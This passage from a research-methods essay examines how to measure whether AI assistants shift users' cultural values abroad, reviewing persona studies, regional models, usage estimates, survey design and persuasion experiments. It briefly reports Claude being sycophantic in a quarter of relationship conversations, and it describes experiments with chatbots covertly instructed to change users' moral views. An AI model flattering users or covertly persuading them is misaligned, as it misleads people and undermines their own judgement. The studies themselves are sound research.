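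Bielik may simply have learned to pick higher numbers. Americans average 6.7 on this question and Slovaks 6.4, so higher answers bring the model closer to both groups and further from Chinese respondents, who average 2.8. Qwen's answers also rose for its worst-matched persona, although its training examples came from Chinese respondents. On a single question, a general rise in answers can look like cultural learning if the target group gives high answers.

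A more convincing test would use dozens of held-out questions on several subjects, including some where the target group gives low answers, and would reverse some of the scales. Researchers should also train a copy of the model on the same examples with the answers shuffled. If that copy also improves, the gain comes from practice with the format.

### Local models and the foreign models beneath them

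Many regional models start from a foreign one. For example, SEA-LION is a Singaporean family of models for Southeast Asia. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), its developers built version 3.5 on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and version 4 on Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In each case they continued the pretraining on text in regional languages. Barkin argues in Asia Times that SEA-LION's core logic remains tied to its original American training. The article reports no test of this, and the versions built on Qwen started from a Chinese model.

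Comparing a regional model with its parent shows what the local training added. Tan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model, which is built on Llama, alongside Llama 3.1 8B. Before any fine-tuning, SEA-LION predicted Singaporean groups' answers slightly better (53.0% against 51.4%). An AI judge also preferred SEA-LION's written answers to GPT-4.1's 43% of the time, compared with 29% for Llama's, though this overall verdict could reflect style as well as values. After both models were trained on Singaporean survey answers, Llama predicted the groups' answers better (68.5% against 64.2%).

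*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the developers' own report on a newer version, mainly tests whether the model can relate cultural items to one another in the local language. This is useful, but a model that knows what every dish at a Javanese wedding means could still advise the bride to put herself first, so the test doesn't show which values the model's advice reflects.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a Thai and a Nordic model with Llama 3 8B, on which both are based. Neither did better than Llama on exam questions about its home culture. The Thai model scored 45.8% against Llama's 47.1%, and the Nordic model scored 61.4% against 62.4% in Norwegian. Native speakers also rated the models' written answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted local norms. The Thai model got 3.0 and Llama 3.5, and in Norwegian the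 Nordic model got 1.8 and Llama 2.9. The Thai model did write more fluently than Llama (3.0 against 1.0).

There were only 15 raters for six languages, so a half-point difference is weak evidence. The Nordic model also did badly in English, which suggests its problem was poor general ability more than a foreign outlook. Both models are small and from the Llama 3 generation, so their failure is limited evidence of what a well-funded local model could do now.

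Wedgwood and colleagues included local models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting local answers. But their score measures how much a model improves on its own default answer in English. A local model whose default is already close to local opinion has little room to improve and would score near zero. It would be fairer to compare how far each model's predictions remain from local answers.

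### Telling adaptation from stereotype

A model can move towards a country's average by exaggerating what outsiders say about the country. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a model playing an Indian person was asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house. It said such discussions were common in India because of cultural and family expectations. The answer includes the right country and a plausible value, but it wouldn't help a couple understand their own argument.

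Held-out questions can expose this, especially where the facts contradict the national stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 predicted above-average optimism about science and technology in Argentina and Colombia, where it is below average. It also missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. Its predictions improved most on religion, where national reputations are well known. A tester should therefore report results separately for questions with surprising and unsurprising answers. The test should also include questions on which the country agrees with the model's default answer, which a good model would not change.

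Giving the model the wrong country is another useful control. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) explains the reasoning. If a model attaches one expectation to each country's name, adding the name should change its answers a lot, and adding details such as age and education should change them little further. An Indonesian widow of 70 and an Indonesian student would then get much the same advice. The paper concludes that silicon sampling does rely on such country-level assumptions.

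The spread of answers within a country is therefore worth measuring directly. Yao and colleagues found that models playing people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore varied less between demographic groups than real people did. Regional and fine-tuned models also varied too little. Among the human participants, groups within one culture differed on Schwartz's values nearly as much as the four cultures did (0.306 against 0.354).

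The local people who rate the advice should also say whether it relies on a cliché. AI judges are a poor substitute for them on this question. In the Singapore study, the AI judge agreed with human raters fairly well about values (a weighted kappa of 0.631, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about whether an answer sounded like an authentic member of the group (0.318).

### What should the answers match?

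A tester can measure the gap between an assistant's advice and local opinion without deciding whether the assistant should close it. But anyone who says that a prompt or a local model has fixed the bias is assuming a target for that advice, and people disagree about what the target should be.

Suppose a woman who is about to marry wants to keep her job, but her fiancé's family expects her to give it up, and 70% of people in her country agree with the family.

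Much of the research aims to make models match local opinion. *LKValues* (2026), for example, trains models on 40 Sri Lankan values drawn from a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The argument for this approach is that a foreign company has no standing to overrule a society, and that the woman could lose her family's support if she follows advice that ignores local expectations. By this standard, the assistant should usually suggest giving up the job. But if it reproduced the split in opinion exactly, its advice would be random, with a 30% chance of telling her to keep working.

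It is also unclear whose opinion counts, since women may disagree with men and people may misjudge what their neighbours think. Yao and colleagues found that models' imitations were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own values. If most people privately accept working wives but believe that others don't, an assistant that repeats the supposed norm helps to preserve it.

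**Human-rights standards** would be the same everywhere. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to work and to free choice of employment. The assistant could explain the family's concerns and the risks of defying them, but could not tell the woman that she must obey. These standards protect people whose own society would outvote them. They do not settle what she should do, since she is equally free to leave the job. Critics can also object that an American company would interpret the rights for the most widely used assistants.

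**Showing the range of views** would mean explaining why some women in her position keep working, why others stop, and what compromises families reach, then leaving the decision to her. OpenAI's default approach to moral questions is similar. Showing the range allows for disagreement within the country, and the assistant doesn't have to guess her values from her nationality. However, like OpenAI's relationship advice, it treats the decision as the user's alone. A balanced list may also be little help to someone who asked what to do.

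Each target needs its own score:

| Target | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Local opinion | Distance from what residents would advise, reported separately for women and men |
| Human rights | How often the reply says or implies that she must obey |
| Range of views | How many of the positions residents hold appear, and whether residents who hold them find the description fair |

A reply that told her the choice was hers and suggested asking an aunt to mediate would pass the second test, do moderately well on the third and probably do badly on the first. The first score matters for measuring influence, even to someone who doesn't think assistants should aim to match local opinion, because an assistant could meet the human-rights standard every time and still bring in a norm that most people in the country do not hold.

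## Finding out who uses the assistants and what they notice

A lean in an assistant's answers matters abroad only if people there ask the questions that bring it out. This is the third link in the chain, and a tester can estimate its size by multiplying three numbers:

value-laden conversations per week = users × conversations per user per week × share of conversations that touch on values

Suppose a country has 40 million users who each have 20 conversations a week, and 2% of those conversations ask for personal advice. These invented numbers give 800 million conversations a week, of which 16 million are value-laden. Published figures exist for parts of this calculation, but the share of conversations that ask for personal advice is much less certain than the other inputs.

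### How many people use an assistant

The broadest country figures come from Microsoft. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, with shares of 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% in Thailand. An article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), adds 33.0% for the United States, 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South. It also gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which was the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's published dataset is therefore safer to use than press summaries.

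*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft makes these estimates. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, multiplies it by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, and scales the result up to account for phone use. The last step assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their general web use. That is a big assumption in countries where most people go online only by phone.

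Many people also refuse to share their data with Microsoft. Where fewer people than the world average agree, Microsoft blends the country's own figure with the global one, which makes unusual countries look more typical. If people in a country agree half as often as average, and the raw data show 40% using AI against 16% worldwide, the published figure would be 28%. Data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries are given a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The measure also omits AI features inside other software, so it would probably miss someone who uses an assistant only within a messaging app.

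OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT, but they come from the service itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than a billion and published country-by-country data for the first time. Over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, ranks countries by messages per person. The data leave out company accounts, the coding tool Codex and countries where OpenAI does not operate.

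### How often they ask for advice

The only available figure for ChatGPT's total traffic is old. Elfsight, a software vendor, puts it at about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Elfsight also reports 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024 and 900 million in February 2026, which implies between 19 and 58 prompts per user per week. If we assume 30 prompts and guess that a conversation contains five, each user has about six conversations a week.

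Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the best source on what share of conversations seek personal advice. In roughly 6% of the Claude.ai conversations it covers, from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health (27%) and careers (26%) were the most common subjects of these conversations, and relationships made up 12%. Anthropic filtered the sample for unique users, so heavy users count for less in it than in Claude's total traffic.

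Thailand has about 50 million people of working age. If 13.4% of them use an assistant, those 6.7 million users would have about 40 million conversations a week. How many of those conversations touch on values depends almost entirely on how "touching on values" is defined.

| What counts as touching on values | Share of Claude conversations | Thai conversations per week |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on relationships | 0.7% | 0.3 million |
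| Emotional support and personal advice, as Anthropic defined them in 2025 | 2.9% | 1.2 million |
| Any personal guidance | 6% | 2.4 million |
| Anything that calls for judgement more than facts | 44% | 18 million |

The 2.9% comes from BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*, and the 44% from Huang and colleagues' study of values in Claude's replies. The largest result is about 60 times the smallest, so an exposure figure means little without its definition. The narrow definition suits a claim about family norms, while the widest would suit one about tone or about whose examples the assistant uses.

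All four rows depend on the assumption that Thais use ChatGPT and other assistants much as people worldwide use Claude, which nobody has shown. The estimate may also be too high, because Microsoft counts anyone who used AI during the quarter, while the message count is per weekly user.

At these rates, the average user asks for personal guidance about once every three weeks and for relationship advice about twice a year. But OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* describes large differences in use between typical users and the heaviest ones. Most people may never ask about their marriage while a few ask every night, and these two patterns would call for very different studies of influence.

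Even a conversation about values does not always expose the user to a foreign norm. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. A sycophantic reply mostly repeats the user's own values. But if the user is quarrelling with their family, taking the user's side may be the individualist advice that critics worry about.

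Outside researchers could measure the share of value-laden conversations for a single country. In its pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic had Claude answer the researchers' own questions about each conversation and returned only totals and summaries. Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one, however little the text supports it. Researchers who ask "Which family value is at stake?" should therefore allow "none" as an answer, or the value-laden share will come out near 100%.

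### Whose assistant they use

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in the second half of 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and low in North America and Europe. Cost and access seem to explain much of this. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and American services restrict access in several of these countries. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek's share was often high where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones.

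Estimating how many people use DeepSeek also requires multiplying its market share by the country's number of AI users. Belarus and Cuba have low AI use, so DeepSeek has a large share of a small market there. The Russian figure is doubtful if it comes from the same limited Windows data as Microsoft's user counts. Some countries have strong local services, so a low DeepSeek share doesn't necessarily mean that most people use American assistants. South Korea, however, has minimal DeepSeek use and the second-largest number of ChatGPT subscribers in the world.

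Counts of website visits miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek publishes its models under a licence that allows this. If a Nigerian firm builds a customer service bot on one, the bot's users don't visit DeepSeek's website and may never learn whose model they are talking to. Any survey of brands would count the retrained Chinese models that Ito and Takaguchi found in Japanese products as Japanese.

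The market share of each country's assistants is only a rough guide to exposure to that country's values. Chinese and American models differ much more on Chinese politics than on family and sexual morality, so a Belarusian who uses DeepSeek may see much the same views on divorce as a Pole who uses ChatGPT. It makes sense to estimate exposure separately for each subject.

### Designing a survey across countries

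A tester needs a survey to learn what users think of the answers and what views people who don't use AI hold, because company logs show neither. The first decision is how to find respondents. In a **probability sample**, every adult has a known chance of selection, for example because interviewers visit randomly chosen addresses. An **opt-in sample** consists of people who have volunteered for an online panel, usually for small payments.

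Opt-in samples are much cheaper but suit this subject badly, because the people who join online panels resemble the people who use chatbots. Even a perfect random sample of internet users would overstate how many people use AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of people in the Global South used AI and 65.7% had internet access, so about 23% of internet users there used AI. Setting quotas for age and sex does not fix the problem, because 60-year-olds on online panels are not typical of their age group. One compromise is to add a few questions on AI use and values to an existing probability survey, run the long questionnaire on an opt-in panel, and use the shared questions to reweight the panel.

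Next, two translators should translate the questions separately and then agree on a version. In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates that version back, and the team compares the result with the original. This catches outright errors but can miss a change in meaning. For example, one translator could render "ashamed" as the Indonesian word *malu*, and another could turn it back into "ashamed". The English versions would match, although *malu* also carries a sense of one's place among other people. Interviewers should therefore also ask a few dozen people in each country to explain each question in their own words.

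A well-translated scale can still work differently in two countries. Suppose that a person's answer to a question about trust follows

answer = τ + λ × trust + chance

where λ is how strongly the answer responds to the person's real trust, and τ is the country's general tendency to give high or low ratings. If λ is 1 in both countries, but τ is 1.0 in one and 0.4 in the other, two people with the same real trust of 3 will answer 4.0 and 3.4. The first country looks more trusting when it isn't.

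Testers can check for this problem with tests of **measurement invariance**, which need several questions about the same thing. The tester checks first that the questions group together in the same way in each country, then that the λs match, and then that the τs match. If the λs match but the τs don't, the tester can compare an experiment's effect between countries but not the average level of trust. The first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had this kind of problem.

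The questionnaire itself should cover at least the following:

- **Use.** Which assistant, in which language, for what, and how often in the past week? Does the user tell it where they live, or has the assistant saved that information? The answers help to estimate how often the model knows the country, which determines how much good naming the country can do.
- **Perceived foreignness.** Show people real replies mixed with replies by local advice columnists, without saying which is which, and ask where such advice would be normal. Asking outright whether ChatGPT is "too Western" puts the idea into people's heads.
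- **Shared values.** Ask whether the advice fits what the respondent believes, and separately whether it fits what their family believes.
- **Trust.** Separate trust in facts from trust in advice. Someone may trust an assistant on tax law but not on marriage.
- **Reliance.** Ask about the last real problem: whom did the person consult first, who else did they ask, and what did they do? In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, but that counts only those who happened to bring it up.

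Asking users whether an assistant's advice seems foreign shows only what they notice. People can be influenced without noticing, so a country's values may be changing even if everyone there calls the advice normal.

### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

A December 2025 study shows that this kind of work is valuable but hard. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and two colleagues (2025), all working at Google, had 3,500 people chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They used the August 2024 version, which has since been replaced.

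The first of its two experiments recruited 200 Americans and 100 people in each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. It left out China because OpenAI's model was not accessible there. People in the six poorer countries rated the chatbot as more humanlike than those in the other four (3.98 against 3.29 on a five-point scale). Some of that gap could come from differences in how people use rating scales. The team could not run the usual invariance tests to check for this, because it chose its questions to capture separate aspects of humanness instead of one overall scale.

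The second experiment avoids much of this problem because it compares people within the same country. The team randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four chatbots. Two had humanlike features, such as a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, and two did not. Within each pair, one was warm, empathetic and curious about the user, and the other was factual.

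People rated the chatbot with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike than the one with neither. They also sent it more messages (d = 0.25), though it wrote more too, which may have encouraged them. But they did not trust it more. To measure trust, the researchers gave people 100 points, worth real money, and let them hand some to the AI, which received triple that amount and decided how much to give back. The difference in trust between the two chatbots was almost exactly zero (d = 0.002), and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as d = 0.2.

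The results differed by country. In Brazil, humanlike features raised engagement and reported trust. In Japan, people who got the humanlike design without the warmth reported less trust and less desire to use the chatbot again. These differences are suggestive at best, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory. Each country had about 100 people per chatbot, enough to detect only fairly large effects (d = 0.4). The study also had six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons with the plainest chatbot. That makes 108 estimates, about five of which would be statistically significant by chance if nothing had any effect.

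Participants also reported how well they felt the chatbot's values matched their own, so this study is the closest thing here to a cross-country survey on the question. Humanlike design made no overall difference to their answers. However, a four-minute conversation about food can reveal little about a chatbot's values. Handing points to a chatbot that could keep them is also quite different from taking its advice about a marriage.

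The team discarded about a third of the people it recruited for the second experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Testers should report such losses by country, in case they change the makeup of the sample. Participants in India answered in Hindi and those in Nigeria in English, which excludes many people in both countries.

### Why users differ from everyone else

A good survey could find that AI users in some country hold more individualist values than non-users even if the assistants had no effect on their values.

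In a hypothetical country, 30% of adults are young, urban and educated. Of these, 60% use AI and 70% hold individualist values. Among all other adults, 10% use AI and 30% hold individualist values. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to hold individualist values.

| | Young, urban and educated | Everyone else | Share who are individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users (25% of adults) | 18% of adults | 7% of adults | 59% |
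| Non-users (75% of adults) | 12% of adults | 63% of adults | 36% |

Users come out 23 points more individualist, purely because of who they are.

Real users are selected in this way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that the leading group there is aged 18 to 24. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, most users have typically male names. Comparing countries has the same weakness. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between AI use and national income per person, and richer populations tend to be more self-expressive anyway.

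Testers should compare users with non-users of the same age, education and city, but surveys rarely record everything else that matters. A woman who has fallen out with her parents may turn to a chatbot because she has nobody else to ask, and the quarrel may also have made her more individualist. If the survey doesn't record the quarrel, a tester may wrongly attribute her individualism to the chatbot.

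### Interviewing the same people again

A panel helps because it compares people with their own earlier answers. If V is a person's score on individualism and U is their use of AI, a simple model is

V = a + g + βU + chance

where a is everything about the person that stays the same, such as upbringing, g is the general trend in the country, and β is the effect of AI use. Subtracting the first interview from the second removes a completely, even if nobody measured it:

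change in V = change in g + β × change in U + chance

The tester then checks whether people who started using an assistant between the interviews changed more than those who did not. In the invented country, the 23-point gap would disappear, because neither group changed.

Such a panel has to be large, mainly because few people start using AI in any one year. Suppose that AI use shifts values by a d of 0.1 and that a person's scores in two interviews correlate at 0.7. The tester would then need about 490 new users, compared with 10,000 continuing non-users, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Use in Thailand rose by one percentage point in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the panel would need to start with about 12,000 people to include enough new users within a year. In South Korea, where use rose by 3.5 points in the quarter, about 4,400 would be enough. Both panels would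 need to be larger to allow for people who drop out. The tester could save money by recruiting more of the people who seem likely to start, such as smartphone owners who have not yet tried a chatbot.

The company logs cannot replace a panel, because Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and does not follow users over time. Panel members could agree to share their chat histories, which would show who asked about family and what the assistant told them. Anthropic also proposes following up with people after Claude has given them guidance.

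Subtracting each person's earlier answers does not remove the effects of other things that change between interviews. A student who leaves a village for university may start using ChatGPT and become more individualist in the same month, both because of the move. It helps to ask about such events and to hold a third interview, which can show whether the person's values had begun to shift before they started using AI, in which case the assistant cannot have started the change.

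## Running experiments on whether users' values change

In an experiment, chance decides who uses the assistant, so researchers can separate its effect from the effect of whatever leads people to start using it, which a panel can't fully do. If the groups are large enough, each will include about the same share of students who have just left their village, so the move cannot explain a later difference between the groups. An experiment is the most direct test of the fourth link, that users change as a result of what they read.

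What an experiment can show depends on five choices.

| Choice | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The default, or a model told to push one view | A slanted model shows what a chatbot could do, and the default shows what existing products do |
| Control group | No AI, AI-written text to read, or a chat about something else | Only a group without AI gives the whole effect of using an assistant |
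| Outcome | Writing, attitude to one issue, value priorities, or behaviour | Any of these can change while the others stay the same |
| Delay | Minutes, weeks or months | A shift that fades within an hour cannot change a society unless something keeps renewing it |
| Participants | Americans, or people elsewhere | Americans' values are already fairly close to the models', so they have less distance to move |

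### Changed writing and changed belief

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to see autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others wrote without suggestions. Nobody told GPT-4o to favour Western culture, but the first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

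The AI's suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The team converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A simple classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian".

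Much of this convergence may come from GPT-4o's text resembling itself. The model supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indians' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'. AI also brought Indian essays closer to unassisted American ones (d = 0.22) than it brought American essays to unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12), which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a shift towards American style. But the Indians accepted more of the model's text, which could explain some of the difference. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote the essays.

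A change in what people write doesn't necessarily mean their values have changed. An Indian who accepts "pizza" to finish a paid task sooner may still prefer biryani. After the writing tasks, participants filled in a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, which the team used to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed. The same data could be used to test for value change by comparing the Indians who had suggestions with those who did not. But with 36 and 24 people in the two groups, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, a d of about 0.74 or more.

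Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in two experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026, that writing with a slanted assistant can change people's attitudes. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote. On a five-point scale, the people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

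About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. But this group was not randomly assigned, so its members may have differed from the control group from the start. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, gives firmer evidence of change because the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw GPT-4's slanted suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move.

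Both models are old. The researchers told both to take a side and measured only short-term effects. An opinion on fracking is also much narrower than a value such as tradition or self-direction, so a shift in one does not imply a shift in the other.

### Warning people about the slant

Barkin thinks the missing label on an assistant's advice is part of the problem, but adding one may not help. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A general warning may have little effect on people who see nothing wrong with the suggestions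 they are shown.

Labelling a model with its country of origin may not help much either. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that such a label made no significant difference to how much the model changed people's attitudes. The conversations had only three rounds, and the researchers did not repeat the test in China. They suggest that a label could matter more when a chatbot argues for something that benefits its own country.

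*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that more specific information, a summary of the AI's values, made people rely less on its suggestions. Relying less on suggestions does not necessarily protect people's views, since the views of those who accepted no suggestions about standardised testing still shifted.

Some users may also react against an assistant's values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that presented the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People's views moved toward the framing if it matched their values and away from it if it clashed with them. If family advice works like this, the average effect could be near zero even though some users adopt a foreign norm and others reject it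 more firmly than before. A tester should therefore also report results by how much people agreed with the assistant at the start.

### Persuasion or a return to the average

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot designed to change moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After each rating, participants talked in Chinese for five minutes with the chatbot, which was built on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without telling participants it was doing so. In the four control rounds, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants then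 rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot's aim depended on the first rating. Above 5, it argued for leniency, and below 5, it argued for strictness. (At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.)

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
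| Control rounds (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes lasted and even grew. But the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway because of **regression to the mean**. An unusually harsh rating is partly due to chance, such as a bad mood, so the same person's next rating of that act will probably be milder.

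Suppose ratings average 6 and a person's first and later ratings of an act correlate at 0.5. Without any persuasion, acts first rated 7.5 would later average 6.75, and acts first rated 3.2 would average 4.6. These figures are very close to the two-week results. We can't detect this drift from the control average, because it combines high ratings that fall with low ratings that rise.

Teng and colleagues answer this objection in their supplement by dividing the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Right after the conversation, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, whereas ratings of the discussed acts had moved in both directions. The differences from the control acts were significant (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though not necessarily of persuasion. People who had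 just discussed an act had a reason to reconsider their rating, while people who had chatted about cats could repeat the number they gave five minutes earlier. A neutral conversation about the same act would have been a better control.

The reply is less convincing about the following two weeks. Between the second rating and the last, ratings fell for the high-rated control acts (p = 0.005) and held roughly steady for the discussed ones. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistent persuasion, but it also means that the gap between the two groups was narrowing. They do not report the comparison that would resolve this, which is the change from the first rating to the last for discussed and control acts that started equally high.

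The paper's effect sizes are also uncertain, because the largest is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results. Dividing the immediate fall of 0.50 points by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives a d of about 0.58, compared with 0.83 in the paper. Views on how severely to punish the acts shifted less consistently, and the overall effect on these views had disappeared after two weeks.

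The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the first rating. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Researchers randomly assigned 124 people to one of two models with different moral programming, had them discuss 20 dilemmas, and tested them again two weeks later. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

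### What conversation adds to reading

Most people who ask an assistant about a problem are using a model that hasn't been secretly told to change their minds. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) came closer to this ordinary use in *Deflecting the Value Compass* by testing GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as "thinking partners". Their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice on each. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to preserve the family's reputation.

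AI was involved only in the second of the three tasks. Before writing their advice, 150 people talked with one of the models for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. After each task, everyone answered 19 items from a newer version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating and combined the results into a single score:

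personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

OC is openness to change. SE is self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. CO is conservation, which includes tradition and security. ST is self-transcendence, or concern for others. The numbers show how many items measure each group.

From the first task to the second, personal focus rose more in the conversation groups than in the reading group. The extra rise was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). By the third task, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant.

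The control group also read AI text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds, not the effect of AI content compared with no AI at all. The text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, but if reading it changed people's values, the full effect of using AI would differ from the published estimate. People in the conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second task, so part of the shift may come from extra time thinking about the dilemma.

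It is not clear that the effect disappeared. Between the second and third tasks, the conversation groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the reading (control) group's rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing between them. With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. The "next task" also came just minutes later, in a session that typically lasted 29 minutes.

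The direction of the shift only partly fits the worry about individualist assistants. Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, meaning that people gave more weight to ambition and status, whereas advice to follow your own wishes against your family's belongs mainly under openness to change. The models also had instructions not to recommend an action or advocate any value, so this experiment does not measure the effect of the recommendations a default assistant often gives when a user asks what to do.

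Rahman and colleagues found that participants used words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but found no sign that different people's advice became more alike. In Agarwal's experiment, essays did become more alike, and the model wrote about half of the text.

A chatbot that openly argues with people seems to change their opinions little more than a written argument does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues asked 266 American adults for their opinion on one of 50 contested topics. GPT-4o then argued the opposite side with some of them for at least ten minutes. A control group instead read one AI-written statement against their view and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with a standard chatbot and 0.93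 with a chatbot that knew personal details about the participant. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.48 and 0.34).

These averages ignore the direction of change. Someone who moves one point towards the AI counts the same as someone who moves one point away, so a chatbot that turned the second kind of person into the first would appear to have no effect. With about 83 people per group, the study could also easily have missed a d below about 0.4. (The three groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives a total of 259.)

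GPT-4o changed its position more than the people did, moving 1.2 to 1.5 points, mostly towards the user. An assistant that changes position this easily may express fewer foreign norms over a long conversation than its first answer suggests. Researchers should therefore save the full conversations and score the later replies too.

### How long the effects last

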